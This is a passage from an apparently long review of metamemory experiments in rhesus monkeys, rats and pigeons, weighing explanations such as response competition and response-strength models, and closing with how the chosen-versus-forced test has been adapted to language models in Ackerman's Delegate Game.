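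Templer and Hampton (2012) published a version of this work as *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*. The thesis gives the scores of all six monkeys. On average, they found the raisins on 80% of chosen tests and 61% of forced tests; guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The table's last column is 100 minus the forced score, the most a monkey could have gained by declining.

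| Monkey | Wait | Forced tests correct | Chosen tests correct | Gap (points, from unrounded scores) | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 12 s | 74% | 85% | 11 | 26 |
| M2 | 6 s | 64% | 83% | 18 | 36 |
| M3 | 6 s | 59% | 84% | 25 | 41 |
| M4 | 12 s | 81% | 89% | 8 | 19 |
| M5 | 48 s | 46% | 69% | 24 | 54 |
| M6 | 48 s | 42% | 66% | 24 | 58 |

M1 and M4 had the smallest gaps between chosen and forced scores, but their high forced scores left them the least to gain by declining, so they may have monitored their memories as well as the others did.

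Templer found a larger problem in her own data. The monkeys did better when the raisins were under one of the two front cups, and declined more often when the raisins were under a back cup. When she analysed front and back cups separately, the difference between chosen and forced tests was not statistically significant for either pair. With six monkeys and only about half the trials in each analysis, she could easily have missed a real but smaller gap. But the overall gap might also have come largely from the monkeys declining tests on the back cups, which an onlooker could have advised them to do.

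The cups all look alike when the tray comes back, so a monkey can use the location of the raisins only if it keeps something in mind during the wait. It might remember the cup, or it might have already decided to take the panel when it saw the raisins go under a back cup. It could do either without judging how good its memory is.

### Tests the monkeys had not practised

An animal trained for a long time on one kind of test may learn which trials to avoid without consulting its memory. Templer reduced this risk by keeping training short, giving the monkeys only 20 sessions of ten trials with the panel before she compared chosen and forced tests. She then gave them three new kinds of trial.

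On no-sample trials the barrier stayed up and the monkey did not see anyone lift a cup. The monkeys declined 96% of these tests and 31% of ordinary ones. Two of them declined every no-sample test, so they never had a chance to learn that taking one brought poor rewards.

Templer next mixed waits of 3 and 96 seconds with each monkey's usual wait. Accuracy on forced tests fell from 92% after 3 seconds to 72% after the usual wait and 29% after 96 seconds, which is close to guessing. The monkeys declined 39% of tests after the usual wait and 91% after the longest. They rarely declined after 3 seconds, though the thesis gives the rate as 9% in one place and under 1% in another.

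Since the length of the wait is a public cue, comparing chosen and forced tests after the same wait is again more informative. Each monkey had 80 opportunities to take a test after 96 seconds and took between one and ten of them. Templer's percentages imply that the six monkeys together got 26 of 45 chosen tests right (58%) and 69 of 240 forced tests right (29%). M5 widened this gap considerably by getting all nine of its chosen tests right. The other five monkeys got 17 of 36 chosen tests right (47%) and 54 of 200 forced tests right (27%).

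Templer reports a significant gap at this wait for two individual monkeys, M5 and M2. M5's gap is convincing, since it got only 15 of its 40 forced tests right. M2's result shows very little, because it chose to take only one test. It passed that test, but it got 10% of its forced tests right, so it would have passed a single test by luck about one time in ten.

Missing samples and long waits both make memory worse, so neither can rule out the possibility that monkeys decline a test because the trial is unusual. Templer therefore needed an unusual trial that made memory better. On a third of trials in the last experiment, the experimenter lifted the correct cup a second time to show the raisins again. The waits were also longer, from 12 to 144 seconds. Forced accuracy was 54% after one showing and 72% after two, while the monkeys declined 56% of tests after one showing and 33% after two.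 Because the monkeys declined less often on the unusual trials, Templer and Hampton argue that no single outside signal controlled when they declined.

Some monkeys fit this account better than others. With the second showing, M4's forced accuracy rose by 22 points, and M4 declined only 8% of tests, down from 53%. M3's forced accuracy rose by the same amount, but M3 still declined 38% of tests, down from 44%. M5's forced accuracy fell from 60% to 40%, and M5 declined about half its tests either way. Each forced score after two showings comes from 20 trials, so some of the differences between monkeys are probably due to chance.

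Templer's results support immediate transfer on only two of these tests, the ones where she analysed the first session separately. When forced and chosen tests were mixed, the gap was already 15 points in the first session, though M1 and M4 had done several mixed sessions at a shorter wait before she lengthened it and began counting. On the no-sample trials, the monkeys declined far more often than on ordinary ones from the first session. For the changed waits and the second showing, she reports averages over 20 and 10 sessions, which leave time for learning. These analyses don't fully support her statement that the monkeys "transferred flawlessly" to every new kind of trial.

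Response competition could also explain much of the evidence from the cups, because the cups and the panel came within reach at the same time. Hampton had avoided this problem by offering the choice before the test. Response competition would make a monkey decline more often when nobody had hidden any raisins or after a long wait, and less often after a second showing, even if the monkey never checked its memory. Later laboratory experiments dealt with this by making the test images unresponsive until the monkey had accepted the test.

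### Remembering which came first

In the 2018 experiment by Templer and colleagues, six monkeys saw five images in sequence and then had to pick which of two had appeared earlier. A monkey could remember both images and still not know their order, so the experiment tested whether monkeys can monitor more than the presence of a single memory.

The monkeys were more accurate, and declined less often, when more images had come between the two they were comparing. They were also more accurate on chosen than on forced tests. Templer and colleagues show the size of this gap only in a graph, but their test statistic (t = 4.29 with six monkeys) implies that the average gap was about 1.75 times the standard deviation of the gaps across monkeys. This ratio, called Cohen's d, can be high even when the gap is small in percentage points, as long as the gap is similar from monkey to monkey.

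Templer and colleagues checked whether the monkeys could have used their own hesitation to decide when to decline a test. The monkeys took longer to decline a test than to accept one, about 1.57 seconds against 1.37. But how far apart the images had been affected how often they declined, not how quickly they responded, so a monkey relying on its own slowness would not have produced this pattern.

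They also checked whether the monkeys declined tests when their memory traces of the images themselves were weak. Traces of images early in the list should have faded more than traces of later ones. The monkeys did not reliably decline more for early pairs or for late ones, although one of the three comparisons fell just short of significance. On this evidence, trace strength for single images does not explain the choices, which is a problem for any account that reduces every decision to a single quantity. The monkeys could still have been responding to the strength of another memory, such as memory for the order.

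Part of the gap must come from the monkeys declining tests on images that had been close together in the list. An onlooker with a written copy of the list could have declined the same tests, but a monkey without one would have had to remember roughly where the two images came to recognise that they were close.

These six monkeys also had practice at declining tests. Before the order task, each had to decline the hardest tests at a rate at least 30 percentage points higher than the easiest, both in a matching task and in a task of judging the length of arcs. The procedures came from *An assessment of domain-general metacognitive responding in rhesus monkeys* (Brown, Templer and Hampton, 2016). The experiment therefore shows that monkeys that already decline hard tests more often than easy ones can do so with a new kind of memory, but not how many untrained monkeys would learn to.

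### Deciding before the test or with the test in view

The cup and order experiments used concurrent judgments, so they don't show how much a monkey gains from seeing the test before it decides. Brown and colleagues (2019) measured this with eight monkeys on a four-image matching task. Each monkey did ten sessions in which the options to accept or decline appeared before the test images, and ten in which they appeared together with the images. Each session had 120 trials, and a third of the trials were forced.

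The monkeys were more accurate on chosen tests than on forced ones in both conditions, and the gap was significantly larger when the images were in view. Cohen's d was 1.58 for prospective judgments and 2.28 for concurrent ones. Forced accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions, so the larger gap came from higher scores on chosen tests.

Brown and colleagues explain this with two memory signals. One is working memory, in which the monkey actively holds the sample during the delay. The other is familiarity, the sense of having seen something before, which arises when the monkey sees it again. A monkey deciding before the test has only working memory to go on, while a monkey looking at the test images has both signals. If the two signals add together, the monkey can separate good memories from bad ones more accurately when it can see the images.

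The same pattern appeared when eleven monkeys could ask to see the sample again before the test, instead of declining it. They were more accurate when they chose to go straight to the test than when they were forced to, and the advantage was again greater with the test in view. They also took longer to choose when the images were present, which fits the idea that they were comparing the images.

But the longer decision time may also have a simpler explanation. When the test is in view, a monkey that already has an image in mind can search for it on the screen before accepting. Brown and colleagues mention this possibility and regard it as compatible with their own explanation. A monkey that doesn't find its image quickly could decline for that reason, and the extra information would then come from its own behaviour during the search.

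Familiarity is a less obvious explanation for two further reasons. The same four images appeared on every trial, so all were familiar and the sample was only slightly more so. In the version where monkeys could see the sample again, the advantage of concurrent judgments also appeared when they had to remember the position of a red dot. All the dots at the test looked the same, and Brown and colleagues admit that it is less clear what familiarity means for a position that is always on the screen.

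The gap also grows with the share of tests declined. The experimenters adjusted the number of touches required for the small reward to keep that share between 30% and 70%. Within that range, the share could still have differed between the two kinds of session, which could explain part of the difference between the gaps.

### Separating working memory from familiarity

If familiarity explains the advantage of concurrent judgments, the advantage should be greatest where familiarity is most useful. *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys* (Nasrini, Dove-VanWormer and Hampton, 2025) tested this with six monkeys by changing the number of images. When the same four images appear on every trial, the monkey has seen all of them recently, so it needs to keep the current sample in working memory. When the images come from a set of 12,000, the sample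 is probably the only image at the test that the monkey has seen recently, so the monkey can pick the one that looks familiar.

Monkeys recognize familiar images well even after long waits, so Nasrini and colleagues made the large set harder by blurring the images with a filter. To check whether the filter caused any difference, they added a third condition with four images blurred in the same way. Unlike Brown and colleagues, they mixed prospective and concurrent trials within each session. They collected 30 sessions of 120 trials from each monkey in each condition.

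They plot the gap for each monkey and also fit a logistic regression, a model of the chance that a monkey answers a given trial correctly. Its coefficients can be converted into percentages for a typical monkey:

| Images | When the monkey decided | Forced tests correct | Chosen tests correct | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four, full colour | Before the test | 64% | 70% | 6.4 |
| Four, full colour | Test in view | 62% | 70% | 7.7 |
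| 12,000, degraded | Before the test | 65% | 74% | 8.3 |
| 12,000, degraded | Test in view | 64% | 78% | 13.6 |
| Four, degraded | Before the test | 64% | 70% | 6.0 |
| Four, degraded | Test in view | 63% | 71% | 7.5 |

The typical monkey was more accurate on chosen tests than on forced ones in every condition. The gap was clearly largest when the images came from the large set and the monkey could see them while deciding, as the familiarity account predicts. Degrading the four images barely changed the gap, so the filter does not explain the result.

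With four images, seeing the test added only one or two points, and the model does not provide good evidence that this small advantage was real. This fits the familiarity account better than the 2019 result does, because familiarity should do little to distinguish the correct image when the same four are constantly repeated. Nasrini and colleagues therefore did not clearly reproduce the advantage of concurrent judgments that Brown and colleagues had found with four images.

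The statistical support for the role of familiarity is moderate. Nasrini and colleagues first compared one score per monkey in each condition and found no significant effect of timing, and no significant evidence that its effect depended on the images. The effect reached significance (p = 0.031) only in the logistic regression on individual trials, which has more statistical power. That model allows monkeys to differ in overall accuracy but assumes that choosing and timing have the same effects on all six. If these effects also differ between monkeys, the p-value understates the uncertainty.

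All the gaps in the table are smaller than the 19-point average in the cup task. The two tasks differ in many ways, but response competition and the position of the raisins could each have widened the gap with cups, but not here. Six to eight points is probably a fairer estimate of how much these practised monkeys gain from choosing before they see the test.

### Rats and pigeons

Foote and Crystal (2007) gave rats a similar choice. A rat heard a burst of noise lasting between two and eight seconds and had to classify it as short or long by pressing one of two levers. Before it could press either lever, it could sometimes decline the test. The rats declined more often when the length was close to the boundary between short and long. They were also less accurate on forced tests than on chosen ones, and the difference grew with difficulty. The rats made their choice before taking the test,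 but the task mainly requires judging a sound they have just heard, and researchers disagree about whether the result involves any self-monitoring.

In 2017 Templer and two colleagues used a task closer to the monkeys', in which rats had to match odours after a delay. The rats decided before the test whether to take it. How often they declined changed appropriately when there was no sample, when they had smelled the sample several times and when the wait was changed.

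Results with pigeons are mixed. Sutton and Shettleworth (2008) found little sign of metamemory in several experiments using delayed matching to sample. Adams and Santi (2011) asked pigeons to remember how long a signal had lasted, and the birds were more accurate on chosen tests than on forced ones. Adams and Santi tested pigeons on a duration task because, if a simple mechanism had produced the same gap in rats, many other species should be able to show it too.

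The pigeons may have succeeded because they can monitor their memory, and delayed matching may have been too hard for them to show it, as Iwasaki, Kuroshima and Fujita (2019) suspect in *Pigeons Show Metamemory by Requesting Reduced Working Memory Loads*. Or a duration task may let an animal produce the gap between chosen and forced tests without monitoring anything, which would also weaken the rats' result. Either way, the pigeons' earlier failure now strengthens the monkey results only on delayed matching.

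The failures are weak evidence because so few animals took part. *Rats did not show evidence of prospective information-seeking*, a pilot study with four rats, points out that the early pigeon studies used three birds and that later pigeon studies with other tasks found positive evidence.

Templer reads a 2008 study by Suda-King as a failure to find metamemory in orangutans, and lists features of its method that might explain the result. The test used only two cups and no delay, so the apes may have had little reason to decline it. The experimenter also moved the cups after an ape had accepted the test, which made it harder in a way the ape couldn't take into account when it chose.

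### How many monkeys, and whose

The chosen-forced gap has appeared in every rhesus monkey study from Hampton's laboratory, but the studies share animals. Hampton tested two monkeys in 2001. Templer and Hampton's six monkeys averaged about six years old in 2009, so most or all of them were probably too young to have been in that experiment. Three of the eight monkeys in the 2019 experiment came from Templer and Hampton's group, so these three experiments used about 13 different monkeys. The six in the order experiment and the six that Nasrini and colleagues tested would raise the total to about 25 if none had taken part before, but the order group had already been in earlier metacognition experiments in the laboratory. For the studies up to 2019, the true number is probably nearer 13.

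Sharing monkeys saves months of training, but these studies aren't independent replications as a result. A habit that one group picked up in early training could reappear in each later experiment. The laboratory also set how often its monkeys declined by changing the number of touches required for the small reward. It did not move monkeys on to the order task if they were not yet declining sensibly.

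Independent support comes mainly from Smith and his collaborator David Washburn. Subias and colleagues cite the pair's experiments, along with those from Emory, as confirming that rhesus monkeys decline tests when their memory is poor. They also note that most laboratory work on metacognition in monkeys has used this species. Templer describes the results from capuchins, a South American monkey, as equivocal.

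*Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection*, from another group, measured monkeys' confidence by how long they would wait for a possible reward. Their waiting did not normally follow how quickly they had answered, so they weren't simply treating fast answers as good ones. When the experimenters disrupted part of the prefrontal cortex, the monkeys began to rely on their speed. This supports metacognition in monkeys, but the study did not compare chosen with forced tests. The evidence for that comparison still comes from perhaps two dozen animals at most in Hampton's laboratory and a smaller body of work from Smith and Washburn.

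## Could the pattern arise without any monitoring of memory?

Hampton's conclusion rests on ruling out the other ways in which a monkey could make the same choices. In his 2009 review, Hampton listed four possible sources of declining:

- Environmental cues are features or events outside the animal that go with difficulty, such as a long delay or a distracting noise.
- Behavioural cues come from what the animal does. Monkeys taking matching tests often look back and forth between the images before choosing, and wrong answers usually take longer than right ones.
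- Response competition is possible whenever the decline option appears beside the test images, as it did in the pigeons' first experiment.
- Introspection, as Hampton uses the word, means that the choice depends on a private state such as the weakness of a memory, whether or not the animal is conscious of it.

### Testing the 2001 experiment against the list

Hampton judged seven lines of research by this list, including two not yet described here. In the tube experiments, apes and monkeys sometimes saw food go into one of several opaque tubes, and they could bend down and look through the tubes before choosing one. In the betting experiments, monkeys bet a large or small number of tokens on an answer they had just given. The table shows which explanations other than introspection Hampton thought could account for each set of results. He rated introspection as a possible explanation in every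 case.

| Experiment | Environmental cues | Behavioural cues | Response competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin judging tones | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Monkeys judging the density of lit pixels | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Monkeys judging whether an image was on a list | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |
| Apes and monkeys looking into tubes | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
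| Monkeys betting on their answers | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |
| Rats judging the length of a noise | Possible | Unlikely | Ruled out |
| Hampton's monkeys in 2001 | Ruled out | Unlikely | Ruled out |

Hampton's own experiment is the only one for which no alternative explanation is marked "possible". New images every day, unfamiliar delays and no-sample trials controlled for environmental cues, and offering the choice before the test removed response competition and most behavioural cues. The betting experiments also separated the bet from the answer, but the monkeys bet after answering. By then they had experienced how long they took to answer, and slow answers were associated with both errors and small bets.

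Baker, one of the two monkeys in the list experiment, shows how behavioural cues might mislead an animal. He most often declined tests on images that had not been on the list, even though he was usually right about them. A monkey consulting its memory should have taken those tests. Hampton suggested checking whether Baker was slow on them, because a monkey that used its own slowness as a cue to decline would do so even on tests it usually got right.

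Wavering is also hard to classify as public or private. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* points out that it involves both a movement others can observe and the animal's own private sense of that movement. If an ape declined a test because it felt itself waver, it would be using a private signal that had nothing to do with its memory.

Hampton left open one behavioural explanation of his results. A monkey's attention might vary, and the monkey might recognise from its posture or general arousal when it is attentive and learn to take tests only then. It would then score higher on chosen tests than on forced ones. This could also explain the no-sample trials, but only if the attentive state depended on a sample appearing.

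Arousal could plausibly produce the pattern, since a picture appearing on a screen might rouse a monkey, and the arousal might fade over a few minutes. But arousal before the test can't explain the later experiment on the order of images, where the monkeys' choices depended on which two images they had to compare.

Hampton was only tentative in attributing the pattern to introspection, because he had not considered every possible explanation. Critics soon argued that he had left out an important one.

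### A model that declines without monitoring

The missing explanation came from a group that defends animal metacognition. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2008), in *The Comparative Study of Metacognition*, used formal models to ask what simple learning could produce when experimenters reward an animal for declining, as Hampton and many others had done. Foote (2010), in *Play It Again*, explains how their model would apply to rats that classify a noise as short or long:

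1. The noise gives the rat an impression of its length, which varies a little from one hearing to the next.
2. Each answer has a response strength, meaning how strongly the rat is inclined to give it. "Short" is strongest for the shortest noises and "long" for the longest. Both weaken exponentially towards the middle of the range.
3. Because declining always earns food, the decline response acquires a strength of its own. This is low, and it is the same whatever the rat has just heard.
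4. The rat makes whichever available response is strongest.

On a forced test the decline response isn't available, so the stronger of the two answers wins, however weak it is.

As an invented example, let the impression x run from 0 (clearly short) to 1 (clearly long). The strength of "short" is e^(−3x), the strength of "long" is e^(−3(1−x)), and the strength of declining is always 0.30. At the midpoint, both answers have a strength of 0.22, so the rat declines, as it does for every impression between about 0.40 and 0.60.

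Suppose the true position of a noise on this scale is 0.45, which makes "short" the right answer, and the rat's impressions of it vary with a standard deviation of 0.15. When forced to answer, the rat is right 63% of the time. When it can decline, it declines 47% of trials and gets 70% of the others right. With an easy noise at 0.10, it declines only 2% of the time and is almost always right, whether or not it is forced to answer.

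This rat declines hard tests more often than easy ones. It also does better on the hard tests it chooses to take than on those it is forced to take, because it declines when its impression is close to the boundary, where it often errs. The model produces both results without estimating the rat's chance of being right.

### From sounds to memories

Crystal and Foote argued in *Metacognition in animals* (2009) that low-level models like this one could explain the results of existing methods, including Hampton's. According to Crystal, their version for Hampton's monkeys replaces the two answer strengths with a single memory trace that decays exponentially, while the strength of the decline response again stays constant. The monkey takes the test if the trace is stronger than the decline response and declines if it is weaker.

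Suppose a trace loses half its strength every 30 seconds and the decline response has a strength of 0.25. A trace that starts at 1 falls to 0.25 after 60 seconds. One that starts at 2, perhaps because the monkey looked at the picture for longer, takes 90 seconds. After a wait of 75 seconds, the monkey would take the test with the second trace and decline it with the first. The model produces a gap between chosen and forced tests at a single delay only if the traces differ in this way. If they all had the same strength, the monkey would take every test at that delay or decline every one.

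When no sample has been shown, there is no memory trace to compete with the decline response, so in this model the monkey declines the test. It needs no previous experience of such trials, and therefore declining on the first one can't rule the model out.

An example with only two trace strengths shows how much the model can explain. Suppose a monkey choosing among four images is right 95% of the time with a strong trace and 25% of the time, the chance rate, with a weak one. The decline response is stronger than a weak trace but weaker than a strong one. Traces are strong on 80% of trials after a short delay, on 40% after a long delay, and never when there was no sample. Accuracy on forced tests after the short delay is then 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.81.

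| Trial | Strong traces | Forced tests correct | Chosen tests correct | Gap | Tests declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short delay | 80% | 81% | 95% | 14 points | 20% |
| Long delay | 40% | 53% | 95% | 42 points | 60% |
| No sample | 0% | 25% | None taken | None | 100% |

This monkey shows every sign that Hampton took as evidence of metamemory. It declines more often after long delays, and always declines when there was no sample. It does better on chosen tests than on forced ones, even when the delay is the same.

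In the example, chosen accuracy stays at 95% whatever the delay, but Templer's monkeys got only 58% of their chosen tests right after the longest wait. Adding more grades of trace would fix this mismatch, because after a long wait most of the traces that still beat the decline response would do so only narrowly, and the monkey would make more mistakes on the tests it took.

### An alternative to metamemory, or a way of having it?

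Crystal treats a model like this as an alternative to metamemory. He and Foote distinguish a primary representation, such as the trace of a picture, from a secondary representation of that trace. They think metacognition requires the second kind, and the model has only the first. They also appeal to Morgan's Canon, the rule that researchers should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process when a lower one is enough.

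They also doubt that transfer tests, which use new pictures or a new task, can show whether an animal monitors its memory. In the model, the inclination to decline is not tied to any picture, so the animal would take it into each new task and decline whenever its other responses were weak. In a later reply, Crystal and Foote asked researchers to consider this possibility alongside the ones on Hampton's list.

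In *Focusing the uncertainty about nonhuman metacognition*, Hampton asked whether models based on competition between responses show that the animals lack metacognition, or instead explain how some animals and people do it. He saw no reason to assume that metacognition is more complex than other cognition. He compared it to secondary reinforcement, in which an animal comes to work for something, such as a token, because it has led to food before. Secondary reinforcement depends on primary reinforcement but isn't necessarily more complex. Metacognition might likewise use ordinary mechanisms and differ only in taking the animal's own mental states as input.

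Hampton also asked whether these models work when the choice comes before the test, which is harder for them to explain. In the rat's case, the decline response competes with the answers themselves, and a poor impression of the noise makes both answers weak. Hampton's monkeys chose between symbols for taking and declining the test, neither of which looked like the picture they had seen. A monkey that remembers the picture well may be strongly inclined to touch it, but the picture isn't on the screen when the monkey makes this choice.

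For the model to work here, a strong trace must make the monkey more inclined to touch the symbol for taking the test. The monkey could learn this because touching that symbol has usually earned it a peanut when its trace was strong and seldom when the trace was weak. But it would then be using the strength of its own memory as a cue, which is what Hampton means by introspection.

Smith's group also thinks the monkeys' choices amount to metamemory, at least in a limited sense. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009), in *Animal Metacognition*, point out that each picture in Hampton's experiment was the right answer as often as the wrong one, so the monkeys could not tell from the pictures whether to decline the test. They conclude that the monkeys were responding to the strength of their memory traces. They expect critics to reply that a trace is just another stimulus, only inside the animal.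 They answer that if everything counts as a stimulus, then even a person's doubts about whether a philosophical proof is circular are responses to a stimulus, and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

They also object to the common inference that an animal lacks metacognition if its choices fit a model that places cut-offs along a scale. Such a model could also describe people who feel that a word is on the tip of their tongue, and nobody would conclude that those people lack metacognition. Crystal and Foote reply that the response-strength model is different because Smith's group proposed it specifically as a low-level process. But whatever the modellers had in mind, the same choices would follow if the quantity in the monkey were more sophisticated, and we can't tell which it is from the model's fit.

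Some critics say that animals learn to decline tests because declining avoids the delay after an error and so brings the next reward sooner. Smith and colleagues also argue that this works only if the animal declines the right tests, since in many of these experiments an animal that always declined would never get a reward. An account based on faster rewards therefore still has to explain how the animal tells which tests are difficult. The response-strength model explains this by having the decline response occur when the memory trace is weak.

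The disagreement is partly about what metamemory is. If metamemory only requires an animal to use the state of its memory to decide whether to take a test, then a threshold on trace strength is one form of it, and Hampton's monkeys probably have it. If the animal must also represent its memory as a memory, the 2001 results don't show metamemory, because a threshold would produce the same results.

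The case is different when the test images and the decline option appear together, because response competition could then produce the same choices.

### Could a monkey learn the pattern from rewards alone?

The response-strength model assumes that the decline response has a certain strength, without detailing how an animal would learn it. Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals*, used a simple model of learning from rewards to explain results that Smith's group considered especially hard to explain this way.

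In 2006, Smith and colleagues had two monkeys judge whether a box contained few or many lit pixels, with the option to decline. The monkeys got their results only at the end of each block of trials, with all the rewards first and then all the penalties, so they could not tell which answer had earned which reward. One monkey still declined sensibly, most often near the density where he switched from answering "sparse" to "dense", even though his errors were not concentrated there. He declined equally often at two densities, although he got 95% right at one and 24% right at the other.

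In 2010, Couchman, Coutinho, Beran and Smith kept the delayed feedback but also moved monkeys between quite different tasks. The monkeys continued to decline the hardest trials, even though what they had learned about pixels would help little in judging the length of lines, for example. Smith and colleagues concluded from these experiments that the monkeys' choices did not depend on associations between particular stimuli and rewards. Le Pelley showed that his model could reproduce the main findings of the 2010 study.

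An associative model can cope with the delayed feedback in the 2006 experiment partly because the successful monkey briefly received immediate feedback on the easiest boxes when he started on a new range of densities. A learner could generalise from these boxes, responding strongly to very sparse or very dense ones and more weakly to those in between. A decline response of constant strength would then be the strongest response near the point where "sparse" and "dense" were equally strong, which is where this monkey declined most often.

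Smith's group has also replied with evidence from capuchins. Six monkeys learned to give a "middle" response to boxes of intermediate density but hardly ever declined those same boxes. The experimenters then lengthened the penalty for errors to 90 seconds and removed the easiest boxes, which made declining much more worthwhile. Five of the six still hardly ever declined. Smith and colleagues argue that if declining were a product of ordinary reward learning, the capuchins would have learned it as readily as the middle response.

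This is a reasonable objection to any model in which rewards for avoiding errors are enough to explain the pattern. But Crystal, who gives such failures little weight, cites a 2016 study in which capuchins did adjust how often they declined the test according to the risk.

Smith, Couchman and Beran (2012), in *The highs and lows of theoretical interpretation in animal-metacognition research*, describe an emerging consensus that animals share functional parallels with conscious metacognition in people. Crystal objects that claiming a consensus does not resolve the controversy. He also thinks faults in the details of Le Pelley's model matter little, because the model is meant only to show that an animal could in principle produce these patterns without metacognition.

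This sets a higher standard for the defenders of metacognition than for their critics, who need only one model that fits. To remedy this, Crystal proposes that the defenders build an equally explicit model of metacognition. Researchers could then look for experiments in which the two kinds of model predict different results.

The defenders also disagree about whether delaying feedback is a good approach. Hampton thinks it is unlikely to reveal much about how metacognition works, because an animal declines a test only if it benefits from doing so. He would rather vary one possible cue at a time and see which ones the animal uses.

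Foote tried to design an experiment whose results the response-strength model could not explain. Seven rats classified noises as short or long. On some trials they could choose to hear the noise again before answering, and on others they had to. Foote assumed that a rat able to recognise when it was performing badly would choose a repeat at those times, and would go on performing badly for the rest of the trial. Such a rat should do worse after a repeat it chose than after one it was forced to take. The response-strength model predicts no such difference.

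With the difficult noises, the rats were about 5 percentage points less accurate after a repeat they had chosen (95% confidence interval: 2 to 8 points). But they chose to repeat 67% of difficult noises and 64% of easy ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If they were monitoring their performance, they were not making much use of it. A lasting distraction such as an itch could also make a rat more likely both to ask for a repeat and to make an error afterwards.

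### What survived a test of seven hypotheses

In *Evaluation of seven hypotheses for metamemory performance in rhesus monkeys*, Basile, Schroeder and colleagues (2014) tested competing explanations using one kind of task in Hampton's laboratory. Their monkeys could take a memory test immediately or see the answer again first. The study built on the tube experiments, in which monkeys had looked for food mostly when they didn't know where it was.

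Six of the seven hypotheses explained the pattern without memory monitoring. The monkeys might have been relying on their own behaviour, on response competition or on a response learned by rote. They might have been reacting to something unexpected, or following a general habit of searching. Or they might have used their posture to keep track of the answer. This can happen in simpler memory tasks, where an animal that has seen a light above a door may stay turned towards that door until it can move.

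Basile and colleagues found no evidence for any of these six, but repeatedly found evidence for the seventh, memory monitoring. The monkeys chose to see the answer again when their memory was poor, whether because of natural variation or because the experimenters had weakened it. The researchers also found limited evidence that the monkeys monitored how easily a memory came to them.

Basile and colleagues concluded that monkeys can use the strength of a memory as a cue for seeking information. Their results are strong evidence against several simple explanations. But Crystal could accept their conclusion and still deny that it shows metacognition, because the response-strength model also depends on memory strength. He still considers testing specific alternatives, as they did, more productive than looking for flaws in the models.

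Hampton (2019) later concluded that monkeys use a variety of signals, some public and some private. He also cites evidence that metacognition in monkeys gets worse when they do a second task at the same time. This doesn't easily fit a model in which declining has a constant strength and is chosen automatically when it is the strongest response, unless the second task also weakens the other responses.

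### Would it be evidence of consciousness?

Even if the monkeys do monitor the strength of their memories, they may not be conscious of them. Hampton compares declining a test to what the neuropsychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz called a "commentary response", which reflects a subject's assessment of its own experience. Cowey and Stoerig showed in a 1995 study of blindsight that such a response can fail to match performance. Their monkeys could accurately locate a stimulus even when they reported that there was none.

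Shea and Heyes argued in 2010 that merely representing one's own mental states probably doesn't require consciousness. A computer can keep a record of which of its files are damaged, for example, and few people would call it conscious for that reason. They proposed that metamemory would be good evidence of consciousness in an animal if it involved a memory trace that lets the animal use information about something it perceived earlier to guide a range of different behaviours. An experimenter could test for this by checking whether an animal that succeeds at one metamemory task also succeeds at a range of new ones.

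Hampton's 2001 experiment does not meet this standard, because a memory trace that only affected the choice between two symbols could have produced his results. In later experiments, monkeys have also used their memories to decide whether to see a sample again, and some have transferred their skill at declining tests to other kinds of test. This is closer to what Shea and Heyes propose. But Crystal and Foote point out that a constant inclination to decline could also transfer between tasks. A more convincing test would require the monkey to use what it remembers in a new way, such as by looking for the particular information it has forgotten.

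## Do language models score higher on the questions they choose to answer?

To give a language model Hampton's test, an experimenter needs a counterpart for each part of the test, and most parts have one.

| Part of the monkey's trial | Counterpart for a language model |
|---|---|
| Sample | The text from which the model learned a fact during training |
| Delay | None |
| Forced test | A question the model has no permission to skip |
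| Decline option | Passing, handing the question to a teammate, or answering "I don't know" |
| Reward | Points described in the instructions, on top of whatever earlier training rewarded |

An experimenter can't weaken a language model's memory by waiting, as one can with a monkey's, because what the model learned in training doesn't fade over time. Some of its memories are nonetheless weaker than others, because the training text mentions some facts thousands of times and others once. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should invent at least 20% of the birthdays it gives. But someone testing a commercial model rarely knows how often a particular fact appeared in its training text, and usually has to judge the strength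 of the memory by whether the model answers correctly.

Language models also have nothing equivalent to hunger. A monkey takes a test because it wants the peanut, whereas a model is told that a correct answer earns a point, and how much this affects its choice depends on its training. A model's reward is therefore harder to control than a monkey's.

In other ways the model is easier to test. It can read the rules, which a monkey needs months to learn. If each question comes in a new conversation, the model can't be tired or distracted on some trials, so these can't explain a gap between its chosen and forced scores, as they might in monkeys. The experimenter can also ask the same question with and without the option to skip it, as Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) did in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*.

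The timing of the choice is the hardest part to copy. Hampton's monkeys chose between two symbols that looked the same on every trial, so they could not tell from the screen how hard the test would be. A model has to see the question before it can decide whether it knows the answer, and the question may look hard. If the question comes with a list of possible answers, the model is more like a monkey that chooses with the test images in view.

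### Ackerman's Delegate Game

The most thorough attempt to adapt the monkey design is the Delegate Game, in which a model can hand a question to a teammate. Ackerman published it in 2025 and presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. He tested 17 models released by six companies between February 2024 and August 2025, including GPT-5 without its reasoning mode, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 3.

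He used 447 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers. He also drew 500 at random from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions on many topics. The two sets differ in both content and answer format, so he made a short-answer version of GPQA and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA.

In the forced test, each model first answered every question with no option to delegate. Average accuracy across the models ranged from 30% to 75% on multiple choice and from 9% to 42% on short answers. The test wasn't completely forced, because models sometimes refused to answer a short-answer question, usually saying that they didn't know. Ackerman left those questions out, but they were probably among the ones a model would have been most likely to delegate.

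In the game, the model first saw a record of 50 earlier questions. The record included the model's own answers, without marking them right or wrong, and showed which questions the teammate had got right. Ackerman invented the teammate and so could set its accuracy. The model then saw a new question and either answered it or passed it to the teammate. Its instructions were to get as many right answers for the team as possible.

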